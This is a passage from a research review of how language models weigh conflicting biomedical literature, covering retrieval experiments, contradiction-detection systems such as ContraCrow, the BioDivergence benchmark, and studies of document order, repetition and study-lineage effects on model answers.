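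The key could also make accurate passages look bad. *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) reports an average of 141 cells per gene in the K562 experiment's dataset. A passage that correctly reported an effect too weak to detect with so few cells would raise the score of a pair the key marks as false.

### Passages about other cells

Newsham and colleagues suggest that the literature was not specific enough to K562 cells, and their own example supports this. The first passage on ATR and CD47 mentions "abscopal" activity, the shrinking of tumours outside the irradiated area. Hsieh and colleagues saw CD47 rise in various irradiated solid tumours, whereas K562 is an unirradiated leukaemia line.

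Radiation seems to raise CD47 by different routes in different tumours. The review *Roles of the phagocytosis checkpoint in radiotherapy* lists several. In colorectal cancer, the signal runs through ATR, CHK1 and STAT3. In breast cancer, it depends on the growth-factor receptor HER2 and runs through NF-κB. In the brain tumour glioblastoma, it starts with the burning of fatty acids. Evidence that ATR matters for CD47 in one of these cancers is therefore weak evidence that it matters in leukaemia. The retrieved passages supported the right answer for K562, but they could easily have supported the wrong one.

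If mismatched cells were the main problem, describing the experiment should help the model discount passages about other cells, and so raise the AUROC more with papers in the prompt than without them. Describing the disease, the measurement and the screen raised it by about 0.035 in both cases, from 0.551 to 0.586 with papers and from 0.587 to 0.623 without, so there is no sign that Gemma 2 used the description to choose between passages. Naming only the disease and the measurement raised the AUROC less with papers (by 0.016) than without them (by 0.038).

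A more direct remedy would be to retrieve only papers on CML cells and mRNA, which Newsham and colleagues propose but did not try. The closest later evidence comes from *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used chains of regulatory links between genes instead of papers. They trained a small model to predict whether a gene's expression would rise, fall or stay the same. Averaged over the three outcomes, its accuracy was 67.7% with no chains, 66.6% with chains chosen without regard to the cell, and 68.1% with chains chosen to fit the genes active in that cell. The mismatch explanation predicts this order, but the differences are very small.

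### A loss of confidence

Newsham and colleagues explain the drop by saying that papers, and especially caveats about papers, made Gemma 2 less certain and so less likely to give high probabilities. Lower probabilities alone could not reduce an AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Lower confidence could still reduce the AUROC in two ways. First, rounding can create ties. If a true pair scores 0.34 and a false pair 0.26, the true pair ranks higher. Divide both scores by ten and round to two decimals, and both become 0.03, a tie that counts as half. Second, confidence may have fallen unevenly. In the prompts with literature, about 58% of pairs had passages and the rest had a note that the search had found nothing. If the note lowered scores more than the passages did, Gemma 2 would partly have ranked pairs by whether a paper existed. That ranking has an AUROC of only 0.515,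 so mixing it with a better one would lower the result.

Passages may instead have made the model too confident. Yuan and colleagues gave several models background knowledge about drugs and genes and asked whether each drug would change each gene's activity. The correct answer was yes in 29% of cases, but Mistral 7B answered yes in 92%. A model can nearly always find some plausible connection between two well-studied molecules. Published passages are much more likely to report a link than the lack of one, so they could easily raise the scores of many pairs that have no effect. To decide between these accounts, we would need separate probabilities for pairs with and without passages, but Newsham and colleagues report only AUROCs for the full set.

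### A small model

Gemma 2 9B was small when the researchers used it, and Google has since released Gemma 4. The researchers expected larger models and models trained to reason to do better. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with either kind, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

Larger models tend to be better at identifying causal links. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports tests of 12 models on six benchmark graphs using F1, a score that is high only when a model finds most of the true links and proposes few false ones. On one graph, the score rose from 0.444 for a small version of Gemma 4 to 0.780 for a 31-billion-parameter version. On another, it rose from 0.280 to 0.391, although the much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored only 0.220.

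Stronger models may also benefit more from retrieved papers. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested how well models could predict scores on AI benchmarks from written descriptions. Searching for papers improved GPT-5's predictions but not Qwen3 32B's. However, GPT-5 ran more searches with more varied queries, so it may have found better papers rather than used them better.

Larger language models still did poorly when tested on predicting changes in gene expression. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol about 2,000 questions about whether a gene's expression would rise, fall or stay the same, giving it chains of regulatory links chosen for the cell type. It scored 43.7%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%, barely better than the 37.1% of Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Qwen3 4B reached about 70% on the full test after Kim and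 colleagues trained it on results from similar experiments.

Adding literature to the prompt can also lower a strong model's scores. In a case study in *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet summarised the function of the gene SHOC2, and its scores were 12% to 45% lower, depending on the measure, when the prompt included literature. The case study covered only one gene, and the scores depended on a reference summary, so the model could have lost points for correct details that the reference omitted.

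Repeating the K562 test with a newer model would raise another difficulty, because the screen dates from 2022 and the model may have been trained on text about its results. *AssayBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 were the best of the tested systems at predicting which genes would matter in laboratory screens. But language models lost more accuracy on the newest screens than a specially trained predictor did, possibly because their training data included papers related to the older ones. Adding papers to a model's prompt will also help less if it was already trained on them.

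### When indirect effects count

Papers did better in one part of the analysis. The K562 key includes indirect effects, but a paper often reports a single step. A model might read that A affects B and that B affects C, but find no paper that mentions A and C together. It could then score both steps correctly and still miss that A affects C.

Newsham and colleagues corrected for this with a transitive closure. They drew an arrow for every pair of genes that Gemma 2 scored above a threshold, then added an arrow from one gene to another wherever a path of arrows already connected them, so A → B and B → C also produce A → C.

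After the closure, papers and gene descriptions improved the AUROC in some cases. The best result, 0.607, came from a prompt with papers, the disease, the measurement and the advice on evidence. The same prompt had scored 0.580 before the closure. The researchers suggest that papers may help Gemma 2 find direct effects but not indirect ones, which makes sense given what papers report. However, the K562 key can't be used to confirm this because it does not separate direct from indirect effects.

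The best score is still below the 0.625 that the model reached with no papers and no closure, and it is again the highest from many prompts. Most of the other scores fell. A closure also multiplies mistakes. If ten genes have paths to A and B has paths to ten others, one false arrow from A to B can become up to 11 × 11 = 121 false arrows. Applying the closure to the answer key as well gave similar results. Guided reasoning was sometimes much worse here, lowering the AUROC by as much as 0.15.

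### How much of the literature was in conflict

Newsham and colleagues describe their retrieved articles as potentially conflicting. Some surely did conflict, since there were up to 100 passages from different laboratories, tumours and methods, but the researchers did not record which ones. We don't know how many of the 5,762 pairs had conflicting passages, or whether Gemma 2 did worse on those pairs. The researchers deliberately combined opposing sentences for only one pair, ATR and CD47, which the model answered correctly.

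The fall from 0.587 to 0.551 is therefore the effect of adding mixed literature, not specifically conflict. The passages differed from the plain prompt in length, relevance and cell type as well as in how much they agreed. To isolate conflict, an experimenter would give the model the same number of passages about the same pair each time and change only how many opposed the effect. They would also have to decide which passages really oppose each other. If one paper finds that blocking ATR lowers CD47 in irradiated colorectal cancer cells, and another finds no change in CD47 in untreated leukaemia cells, both may be right.

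## Deciding whether two findings contradict each other

Suppose one paper reports that a drug raises a protein in liver cells, and another reports that the same drug lowers it in lung cells. This is a contextual disagreement, in which opposite findings can both be true because the conditions differed. Here, the two tissues may respond differently. If both papers had used the same lung cells, dose, timing and measurement, their findings would be a direct contradiction, and at least one would be wrong.

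A model should identify the type of conflict before weighing the evidence, because a direct contradiction depends on which finding is more reliable, while a contextual disagreement depends on which finding comes from the right conditions. Suppose nine papers tested the drug in the liver and found an increase, and one tested it in the lung and found a decrease. The earlier Beta calculation would give a 99.4% probability that findings about this drug tend to show an increase. That figure would be badly misleading for a question about the lung, because only the paper that found a decrease is relevant.

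A model can also explain away too many conflicts. No two experiments are identical, so it can nearly always find some difference between conflicting papers and conclude that both are right. But a difference resolves the conflict only if it changes the result, and the best way to find out is to vary only that factor within a single laboratory. Roper and colleagues came close to this when they tested quercetin in two cell lines. Most conflicting papers differ in several ways at once, and often nobody has tested which difference matters.

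### Claims without their conditions

Sosa and Altman (2022), in *Contexts and contradictions: a roadmap for computational drug repurposing*, warned that software can create conflicts by leaving out the conditions of an experiment. One method of drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, extracts claims from papers and stores them as a knowledge graph, a network in which "the drug raises the protein" becomes an arrow from the drug to the protein. A program then searches the graph for paths connecting drugs to diseases.

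Suppose too much of the protein in the lung causes a disease. The lung paper then suggests the drug would help, since it lowers the protein there. But if the graph doesn't record tissues, a program that follows the arrow from the liver paper will conclude that the drug makes the disease worse. The two papers appear to disagree about the lung only because the software dropped the tissue. Sosa (2023), in *Contexts and contradictions*, a Stanford thesis supervised by Altman, went on to develop ways of attaching cell types and tissues to the extracted claims.

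Retrieval can cause the same problem without a graph. Papers often name the cells, dose and timing in the methods section but not in the sentence that gives the result. If the search returns only the passage with that sentence, the model can't tell whether the finding applies to the cells in question.

### Searching for contradictions across the literature

In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), mostly at the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, describe ContraCrow, an early system that looked for contradictions between a paper and the rest of the literature. They used models that are now old.

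ContraCrow split a paper into pieces of up to 5,000 characters, keeping the titles of the paper and section with each piece. GPT-4 Turbo extracted claims from each piece, then scored them out of 10 for quality and for whether they applied beyond the paper. ContraCrow passed each claim that scored at least 8 to PaperQA2, which searches for papers and summarises the relevant passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether those passages contradicted the claim.

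It graded each claim on an 11-point Likert scale, from explicit agreement (0) through lack of evidence (5) to explicit contradiction (10). Grades of 8 or higher counted as contradictions. The scale had no grade for "both findings are true in different conditions". The nearest was "nuanced contradiction", just below the cutoff.

The researchers ran ContraCrow on 93 randomly chosen biology papers. It found about 35 claims per paper and marked 6.85% of them as contradicted, an average of 2.34 per paper. The number of contradicted claims varied widely between papers, with a standard deviation of 1.99.

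The researchers first tested ContraCrow on statements they knew to be true or false. They made these from multiple-choice questions about recent papers, turning half into true statements and half into false ones by using a wrong answer option. ContraCrow had an AUROC of 0.842. At the cutoff of 8, it was 73% accurate and wrongly flagged 7% of the true statements. With equal numbers of true and false statements, these figures imply that it caught only about 53% of the false ones.

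The 7% of true statements that ContraCrow wrongly flagged is close to the 6.85% of claims it flagged in real papers. If its false alarm rate were the same on real papers, false alarms could account for nearly all of those flags. The real rate may well be lower, because many claims in papers have no close match elsewhere, and on 42 invented claims that nobody had studied, ContraCrow correctly reported a lack of evidence 98% of the time. The test also left out an important difficulty of real literature, which is deciding whether two experiments are comparable. Each false statement conflicted with a finding from one particular experiment.

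Five experts then checked 100 of the contradictions ContraCrow had found in the 93 papers. Each contradiction went to one expert, who saw the claim, the passages ContraCrow had cited and its reasoning. The experts agreed with 70% of its conclusions, which would leave 1.64 contradictions per paper. They agreed as often with contradictions graded 8 as with those graded higher, so a grade above 8 did not indicate that a contradiction was more likely to be real.

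The 70% figure shows that experts usually accepted ContraCrow's argument after reading it. In a second test, experts judged 30 claims from the same passages without seeing the argument. They agreed with each other 75.5% of the time, but with ContraCrow only 60.4%. ContraCrow had marked 20 of the 30 claims as contradicted, so an expert answering at random would have agreed with it between a third and two thirds of the time, depending on how often the expert answered "contradicted". The sample was small, but the result suggests that reading the argument swayed the experts in the first test.

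Neither test shows that the original claims were wrong. The researchers told the experts to rely only on the passages provided, and not to judge whether a claim was true or a study was good. Skarlinski and colleagues say that contradicted claims can still be valid in their own context. One of their examples is a 1985 claim that, in human fibroblasts, a protein called GBP is found only in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell. Later papers found GBPs in other parts of cells, but both findings may hold if the later researchers used other kinds of cell. Another example looks more like a direct contradiction, although the two studies involved report only correlations. They used similar methods to examine the protein LEF1 in colorectal tumours, and one linked high levels to longer survival while the other linked them to shorter survival.

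Newer models have also struggled to find contradictions within a single paper, where the tissue and methods are often the same throughout. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a test on papers about microbes that cause cancer. Human readers had found 13 contradictions. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one of them, and the other models found none. Three models also invented or misread a total of seven contradictions. When the researchers supplied only the relevant sections, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found six contradictions that were missing from the human list. Some of the models' difficulty therefore came from having to search a long text.

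### Explaining why two findings differ

A useful system should also be able to explain why two findings disagree. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 11,865 pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. In its leading example, researchers in Greece and Thailand tested a cutoff for deciding whether a hospital bacterium, *Acinetobacter baumannii*, is resistant to the antibiotic colistin. The cutoff worked in Greek intensive care units but misclassified 30% of the resistant samples in Thailand. The hospitals, strains and laboratory tests all differed, so both reports could be right.

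For each pair, a model has to choose one of six classes. The examples here use the drug and protein from above.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No conflict | The drug raises the protein, and patients tolerate the drug well |
| Direct contradiction | The drug both raises and lowers the protein in the same lung cells at the same dose |
| Contextual contradiction | The drug raises the protein in the liver and lowers it in the lung |
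| Underspecified apparent contradiction | The drug raises the protein in the liver and lowers it in cells that the abstract doesn't name |
| Evidence insufficiency | Two tiny pilot studies give opposite results, neither of them convincing |
| Unresolved scientific controversy | Many laboratories have reported both results over the years |

The model also has to classify what differed, choosing from 13 "axes". Twelve are specific (population, geography, time period, laboratory test, study design, dose or treatment, disease subtype, genetic background, clinical setting, sample source, definition of the outcome, and strain of organism), and the last is for an unknown factor. The annotation rules allow an axis only if the difference matters to the disagreement, so a different country alone is not enough.

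The benchmark mainly tests clinical differences, and the axes that matter most for laboratory biology barely appear in the data. In an earlier version with 12,500 pairs, disease subtype was marked 1,723 times, while dose was marked 9 times, genetic background 10 times and sample source 5 times. There is no axis for cell type, so sample source is probably the closest fit for the liver and lung papers.

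#### Scores with and without shared articles

Hossain and colleagues trained a small model, based on BiomedBERT, to classify the pairs. They scored it on contextual contradictions using F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 0.52 on the earlier version of the benchmark, in which 94% of test pairs had at least one abstract that also appeared in the training data. After the researchers re-split the data so that no article appeared in both sets, it scored 0.40.

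They attribute the 12-point drop to the removal of shared articles, which the model could have memorised. But Mistral 7B fell by almost as much, from 0.50 to 0.39, even though they never trained it on these pairs and it had nothing to memorise. Something else about the new test set must have lowered the scores.

One likely cause of the drop is that contextual contradictions were rarer in the new data. They made up 27% of the old test set and about 18% of a sample of roughly 1,000 pairs from the new test and development sets. A program that labelled every pair a contextual contradiction, without reading the claims, would find all of the true ones, but only 27% of its labels would be right in the old test set. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.27 × 1 / (0.27 + 1), or about 0.43. At 18%, its F1 would be about 0.30. The trained model's score fell by about as much, so the drop is weak evidence of memorisation.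 Both of the trained model's scores are also only about 0.1 higher than this program's.

Models did even worse at naming the reason for a disagreement. The trained model's F1 across the axes was 0.20 on the new test set. On the old one, it chose the main reason correctly 56.1% of the time, compared with 55.2% for always guessing the most common reason. The researchers also replaced the country, date, laboratory test, patient group or outcome in the text. The trained model changed its classification of the same 115 of 2,500 pairs, whichever detail they replaced. A model that used these details to identify why two findings differed should respond differently to a new country than to a new laboratory test.

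Opposing statements are easier to notice in general question answering. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports an overall F1 of 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini at detecting conflicts in five sets of general questions and documents. We can't compare this directly with the 0.40 on the biomedical test, because the models, labels and share of conflicts differ. But the biomedical test also depended on recognising why findings conflicted, while the general one required only detecting a conflict.

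#### How reliable the labels are

A model may also score low on BioDivergence because some labels are wrong. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, made most of the labels, and a rule-based program supplied others for the training set. Some of the program's labels may have reached the new test set. Underspecified contradictions, a class that came mainly from the program, made up 12% of the sample from the new test and development sets, compared with less than 0.5% of the old ones. Hossain and colleagues don't report having human experts check the labels.

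They did use a model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B, to relabel about 1,000 pairs. The two models agreed on 64%. But both labeled most pairs "no conflict", so they would have agreed on about 56% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.644 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557), or about 0.20, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

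This low figure doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Llama was given only the claims, whereas Qwen was also given the abstracts, which often contain the context that explains a disagreement. However, when the researchers reran Qwen2.5 7B on 100 pairs with the same prompt, it matched the released labels on only 70, for a kappa of 0.46. If the same model often labels the same pair differently, no one can score very high against its labels.

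The benchmark also can't show whether a model distinguishes direct from contextual contradictions, because its test set contains no direct ones. Among the roughly 1,000 pairs that both models labelled, Qwen labelled one a direct contradiction and Llama labelled 66. Llama may have missed context that reconciled the findings, or Qwen may have reconciled findings that directly contradict each other. Experts would have to read the papers to find out.

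### Twelve laboratories and a copying accident

When experimenters invent the evidence, they know the right answer and don't have to rely on unreliable labels. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) used invented evidence to separate deciding which findings are comparable from working out which conclusion best fits them.

In the simplest example, three laboratories, A, B and C, repeated some of each other's experiments under the same conditions. A copying accident then reversed the results in some laboratories' records, so that every increase became a decrease and vice versa. The task is to work out which laboratories' records are reversed.

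Suppose A and B report the same direction for an experiment they shared. The true direction was the same in both, so either both records are reversed or neither is. B and C also agree on an experiment they shared, but A and C disagree on a third. If x is 0 for an unchanged record and 1 for a reversed one, these comparisons are

- x_A ⊕ x_B = 0
- x_B ⊕ x_C = 0
- x_A ⊕ x_C = 1

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ. The first two lines imply that A and C match, but in the third they differ. No answer satisfies all three lines, so the best answers satisfy as many as possible. Reversing all three records leaves every comparison unchanged, so the eight possible answers fall into four pairs.

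| A, B, C | A = B | B = C | A ≠ C | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 001 or 110 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 011 or 100 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 010 or 101 | no | no | no | 0 |

Six answers tie for first place here. For the real test, Zeevi and colleagues used 12 laboratories and 22 shared experiments, and told the model whether the records of two of the laboratories were reversed, which made 24 constraints in total. They checked all 2¹² = 4,096 possible answers in each case and kept only cases where one answer satisfied 23 constraints, one satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21. They produced 48 such cases and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all 12 laboratories.

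#### The same problem written as biology

In one version of each case, the model received the constraints directly. In the others, it received 44 short reports, two for each shared experiment, without being told which reports belonged together. For example, one laboratory reported that CXCL10 mRNA fell six hours after cells were treated with poly(I:C), a synthetic imitation of viral RNA, and another reported the same result in different words. The model had to recognise that both reports described the same experiment and infer that either both laboratories' records were reversed or neither was.

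The researchers could change the biological hints without changing the logical constraints. CXCL10 normally rises after poly(I:C), so if two laboratories both report a fall, this suggests that both records are reversed. If both report a rise instead, the hint changes, but the laboratories still agree, so the constraint is the same. In the "biology-favoured" version, the researchers chose the reported directions to make the second-best answer look more natural. That answer fitted the expected biology in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports than the best answer did. In the "biology-neutral" version, the difference was at most one report.

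They also tried two additions to the biology-favoured version. The first asked the model to find a suitable formal representation and use it. The second made the same request and stated in one sentence that the reports came from paired experiments, each performed independently by two laboratories, but it didn't identify the pairs.

| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints given directly | 43 of 48 (90%) | 46 of 48 (96%) |
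| Biology-favoured reports | 31 (65%) | 13 (27%) |
| Biology-neutral reports | 37 (77%) | 38 (79%) |
| Biology-favoured, asked to formalise | 42 (88%) | 21 (44%) |
| Biology-favoured, asked to formalise and told of the pairs | 41 (85%) | 44 (92%) |

Both models could usually solve the logic. But when the biology in the reports favoured the second-best answer, Claude Opus 5 chose it in 34 of 48 cases. It did so only once when the researchers removed the biological preference. Its choices of the second-best answer fell from 27 to 4 when they mentioned the paired design, even though the biology still favoured that answer. Biological expectations alone therefore can't explain Claude's mistakes, because it could often set those expectations aside once it knew how the experiments were organised.

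Removing the biological preference raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by less, 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 29), so its expectations may have had no effect or a moderate one. The sentence about pairs made almost no difference, but the request to formalise had already brought the score close to what it was with the bare constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol had also helped write the experiments and propose their expected results, so it may have found the wording easier to match, even though the researchers tested it in fresh sessions.

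Four other models also did better once the biological preference was gone. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0 correct answers to 33, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 15 to 38. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 13 to 29 and GPT-5.5 from 6 to 15, but each solved only 35 cases when given the constraints directly, so some of their mistakes were in the logic. The effect was larger on average for the Claude models, though three models from each company are too few to generalize from.

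#### When a surprising result should lose

Zeevi and colleagues caution that satisfying more constraints is not always better science. The answer satisfying 23 constraints was right under the rules of the task because the prompt allowed for one faulty comparison. A working biologist could not assume that only one comparison was faulty. Accepting that answer would mean believing that 15 to 21 more reports went against expected biology, and it might be more reasonable to suspect a second faulty comparison.

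But a model that always reasoned this way would tend to reject new discoveries, treating an unexpected effect as an error even when several laboratories had found it. The expected results in this experiment were only a model's suggestions, which nobody had checked in a laboratory. In real use, a reader needs to know whether the model followed the reports or rejected them, which the answer alone doesn't show. The researchers also saw only final answers, so they could not tell whether Claude had failed to match the reports or had matched them but still answered according to the familiar biology.

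They suggest a model should show which observations it compared and what it inferred from each comparison. For ATR and CD47, it could list the cells, the treatment, the time and the molecule measured in each passage before judging whether the passages contradict each other. A reader could then spot any passage about the wrong cells.

It is unclear how much this would improve answers from real papers. The two reports of each shared experiment always described the same treatment, cells, time and measurement, so the models never had to decide whether a difference between them mattered. The sentence that helped Claude so much also revealed that every experiment had a match. To add that sentence to a set of retrieved papers, someone would first have to work out which of their experiments are comparable.

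## How order, repetition and prior belief shape the answer

When two documents really contradict each other, a model's answer should depend on which one has better support, but it also depends on which document comes first, how often an argument appears, and what the model would have answered without any documents. Researchers have separated these influences by changing one at a time. Most used web pages and small models, so some of their results are more likely than others to hold for biology papers and the strongest models of 2026.

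### One correct document and one incorrect one

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 920 items. Each item pairs a yes/no health question, such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?", with one document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The questions, documents and expert judgements come from a US government programme for testing search engines. The documents are web pages averaging 2,347 words, and some just assert their position, such as one that describes vaping as "not something harmful at all".

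Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave the items to six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A model's answer was whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability. The table shows the six-model average and the results for the model most affected by order (Phi-4) and the newest model (Qwen3.5-9B). The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

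| Documents in the prompt | Six-model average | Phi-4 | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.872 | 0.775 |
| Correct only | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.975 |
| Incorrect only | 0.425 | 0.442 | 0.365 | 0.645 |
| Both, correct first | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Both, incorrect first | 0.714 | 0.653 | 0.815 | 0.811 |

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would score 0.735. When the incorrect document came first, the six models scored slightly lower than that on average, even though the prompt also contained the correct document.

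The low scores with only an incorrect document are partly due to the prompt, which told the models to answer from the supplied text. The effect also varied by model. The incorrect document led Llama 3.1 8B to give wrong answers on 58.7% of the items it had got right unaided. For Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, the figure was 31.9%. But the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B did worse than the original, scoring 41.5% with only the incorrect document compared with 54.7%.

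### How reliable a document must be

Retrieval helps only if the documents are right often enough to make up for the harm they do when they are wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a formula for the break-even point. Suppose a model's accuracy is G with no document, C with a correct one and W with an incorrect one. If a share r of retrieved documents is correct, accuracy with retrieval is rC + (1 − r)W. This is higher than G when

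r > (G − W) / (C − W)

To improve the six-model average, a single retrieved document would have to be correct more than 81% of the time ((0.824 − 0.425) / (0.916 − 0.425) = 0.81). The threshold is 39% for GPT-4o and 87% for Qwen3.5-9B, which did well unaided and lost the most from incorrect documents. The calculation assumes that a source's usual reliability doesn't affect how a model responds to its documents.

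A model that starts with little knowledge has less accuracy to lose from retrieval. Even so, retrieved passages did not improve Gemma 2's ranking of the K562 gene pairs, which was only slightly better than guessing.

### Which document comes first

Reversing the order of the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models that Han and colleagues tested were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 11.1 percentage points on average.

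On a yes/no question, any changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so we can split the average flip rate of 18.6% into two groups. In about 15% of items, the answer followed whichever document came first, and in about 4% it followed whichever came second. The difference between these shares is the 11-point gap. In the other 81% of items, order made no difference.

One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The correct page recommended workouts because they raise HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, another blood fat. The incorrect page denied that exercise directly lowers cholesterol. With near certainty, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second. Taken literally, both pages could be right, so at least one of the benchmark's conflicts is not a direct contradiction.

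Reversing the documents changed 11.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, but the model had no clear preference for either position. About 7% of its answers followed the first document and 5% the second, and it was only 2.1 points more accurate with the correct document first, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy gaps for the other five models were statistically significant, but the tests treated the 920 items as independent even though they cover only 81 different questions.

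Small changes in the set-up may also alter the effect of document order. Han and colleagues found a 7-point advantage for the first document in Meditron3-8B, while Zhang and colleagues found none in the same model with the same basic prompts. Han and colleagues formatted the prompts as chat messages, which might explain the difference.

There is little evidence on stronger models. GPT-4o was 13.4 points more accurate with the correct document first, so being larger and more accurate doesn't remove the effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 also favoured whatever came first, but the size of this preference varied about fivefold between test conditions. Other tests have changed the order of the answer options instead of the documents. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the effects of doing this were mostly small but reached 23 points in GPT-5 mini.

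Flip rates for commercial models also need a baseline, because these models can give different answers to the same prompt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that in two of three such models, reordering the options changed answers about as often as asking the same question twice. Random variation probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's gap, since it would not favour one order. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by using the models' probabilities directly.

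The order effect doesn't seem specific to web pages, so small models will probably show it with biology papers too, although its size could be quite different. There appears to be no published test of the strongest 2026 models that reverses the order of conflicting biomedical documents. A user can check a particular answer by running the prompt several times with the documents in each order.

### When an argument is repeated

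*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models count repetition as extra evidence. It used GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes/no questions with 15,058 web paragraphs, about nine per question. GPT-4o wrote the questions, on subjects from volcanology to oncology. GroupQA has no answer key, so it can measure what changes a model's answer but not whether the change makes the answer more accurate.

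On each of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their prior answer. The documents were distinct in one version and paraphrases of a single document in the other. The table shows how often the models changed their answer and the average number of documents it took when they did.

| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Distinct documents needed | Flipped by paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
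|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did, but only once there were enough of them. In Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents flipped more answers when there were only one or two. A careful reader would learn almost nothing from the fifth rewording of an argument, so Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as agreement.

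The design may exaggerate this effect. The average question has fewer than five paragraphs on each side, so the distinct documents could run out before the paraphrases, which went up to ten. Some of the distinct paragraphs were also poor. One labelled as evidence that diamond mining doesn't help local economies is a bibliography entry for an article on mining and rice farming in Liberia. Several versions of one clear argument might influence the model's answer more than a set like that, even if repetition had no effect of its own.

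Paraphrases also had less influence when the prompt already contained one document on each side. All the models then needed more evidence to change their answers. Distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on the smaller models. A search on a disputed gene pair would often return evidence on both sides, so this setup is the better guide for biology.

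Repeating a document barely changed accuracy when the facts were not in dispute. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events, which the models had no prior knowledge of. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% of 1,900 questions correctly from one document, 72.1% from five copies of it and 71.6% from five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, including a news story and an encyclopedia entry, it answered 87.8% correctly.

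Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of genres, but much of it could come from including one clearly written document. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% on 551 questions where the only document was an encyclopedia entry. When the researchers repeated the test on 252 questions after removing documents that contained the answer's exact or nearly exact words, using different genres still raised the score from 41.7% to 64.7%. This rules out simple word matching as the explanation, but some of the remaining documents could still have been clearer than others.

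These results are consistent if repetition affects which side a model takes but not its ability to find an answer. Five abstracts that restate one experiment on ATR and CD47 would then add little when nothing contradicts them, but could outweigh one better study that contradicts them. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred institutional sources, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

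### Two papers from one study

One study can produce several papers with different titles, dates and analyses. This kind of repetition is more common than word-for-word copies, which are rare. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, would count papers from the same study as separate evidence.

To test the claim that erenumab reduces how often people have migraines, the researchers started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They asked GPT-5.5 whether a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of a separate trial called ARISE was independent evidence. The model correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate calls, the researchers added only the later STRIVE analysis to the main report and asked the model to assess the combined evidence. It labelled the analysis as independent corroboration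 all five times.

The same error occurred with an asthma drug and a class of kidney disease drugs, for a total of 15 errors in 15 calls. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake with exact copies, so it could detect repeated text. When asked directly, it could also tell which papers came from the same trial, but it did not use that ability when it combined the evidence.

Krishna and colleagues then gave the models study identifiers and told them to combine the evidence by trial. In two further cases, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five calls to none, and the model still counted separate trials as independent. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the error every time.

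The test covers only a few drugs, so the repeated calls show that the behaviour is consistent but not that it is common. It also scores the "independent" label rather than the final verdict, which could be correct even when the label is wrong. Still, this is some of the most relevant evidence for biology, because it uses real papers and a recent model. The problem may be harder to fix for laboratory work, because experiments on cells usually lack the registration numbers that clinical trials usually have.

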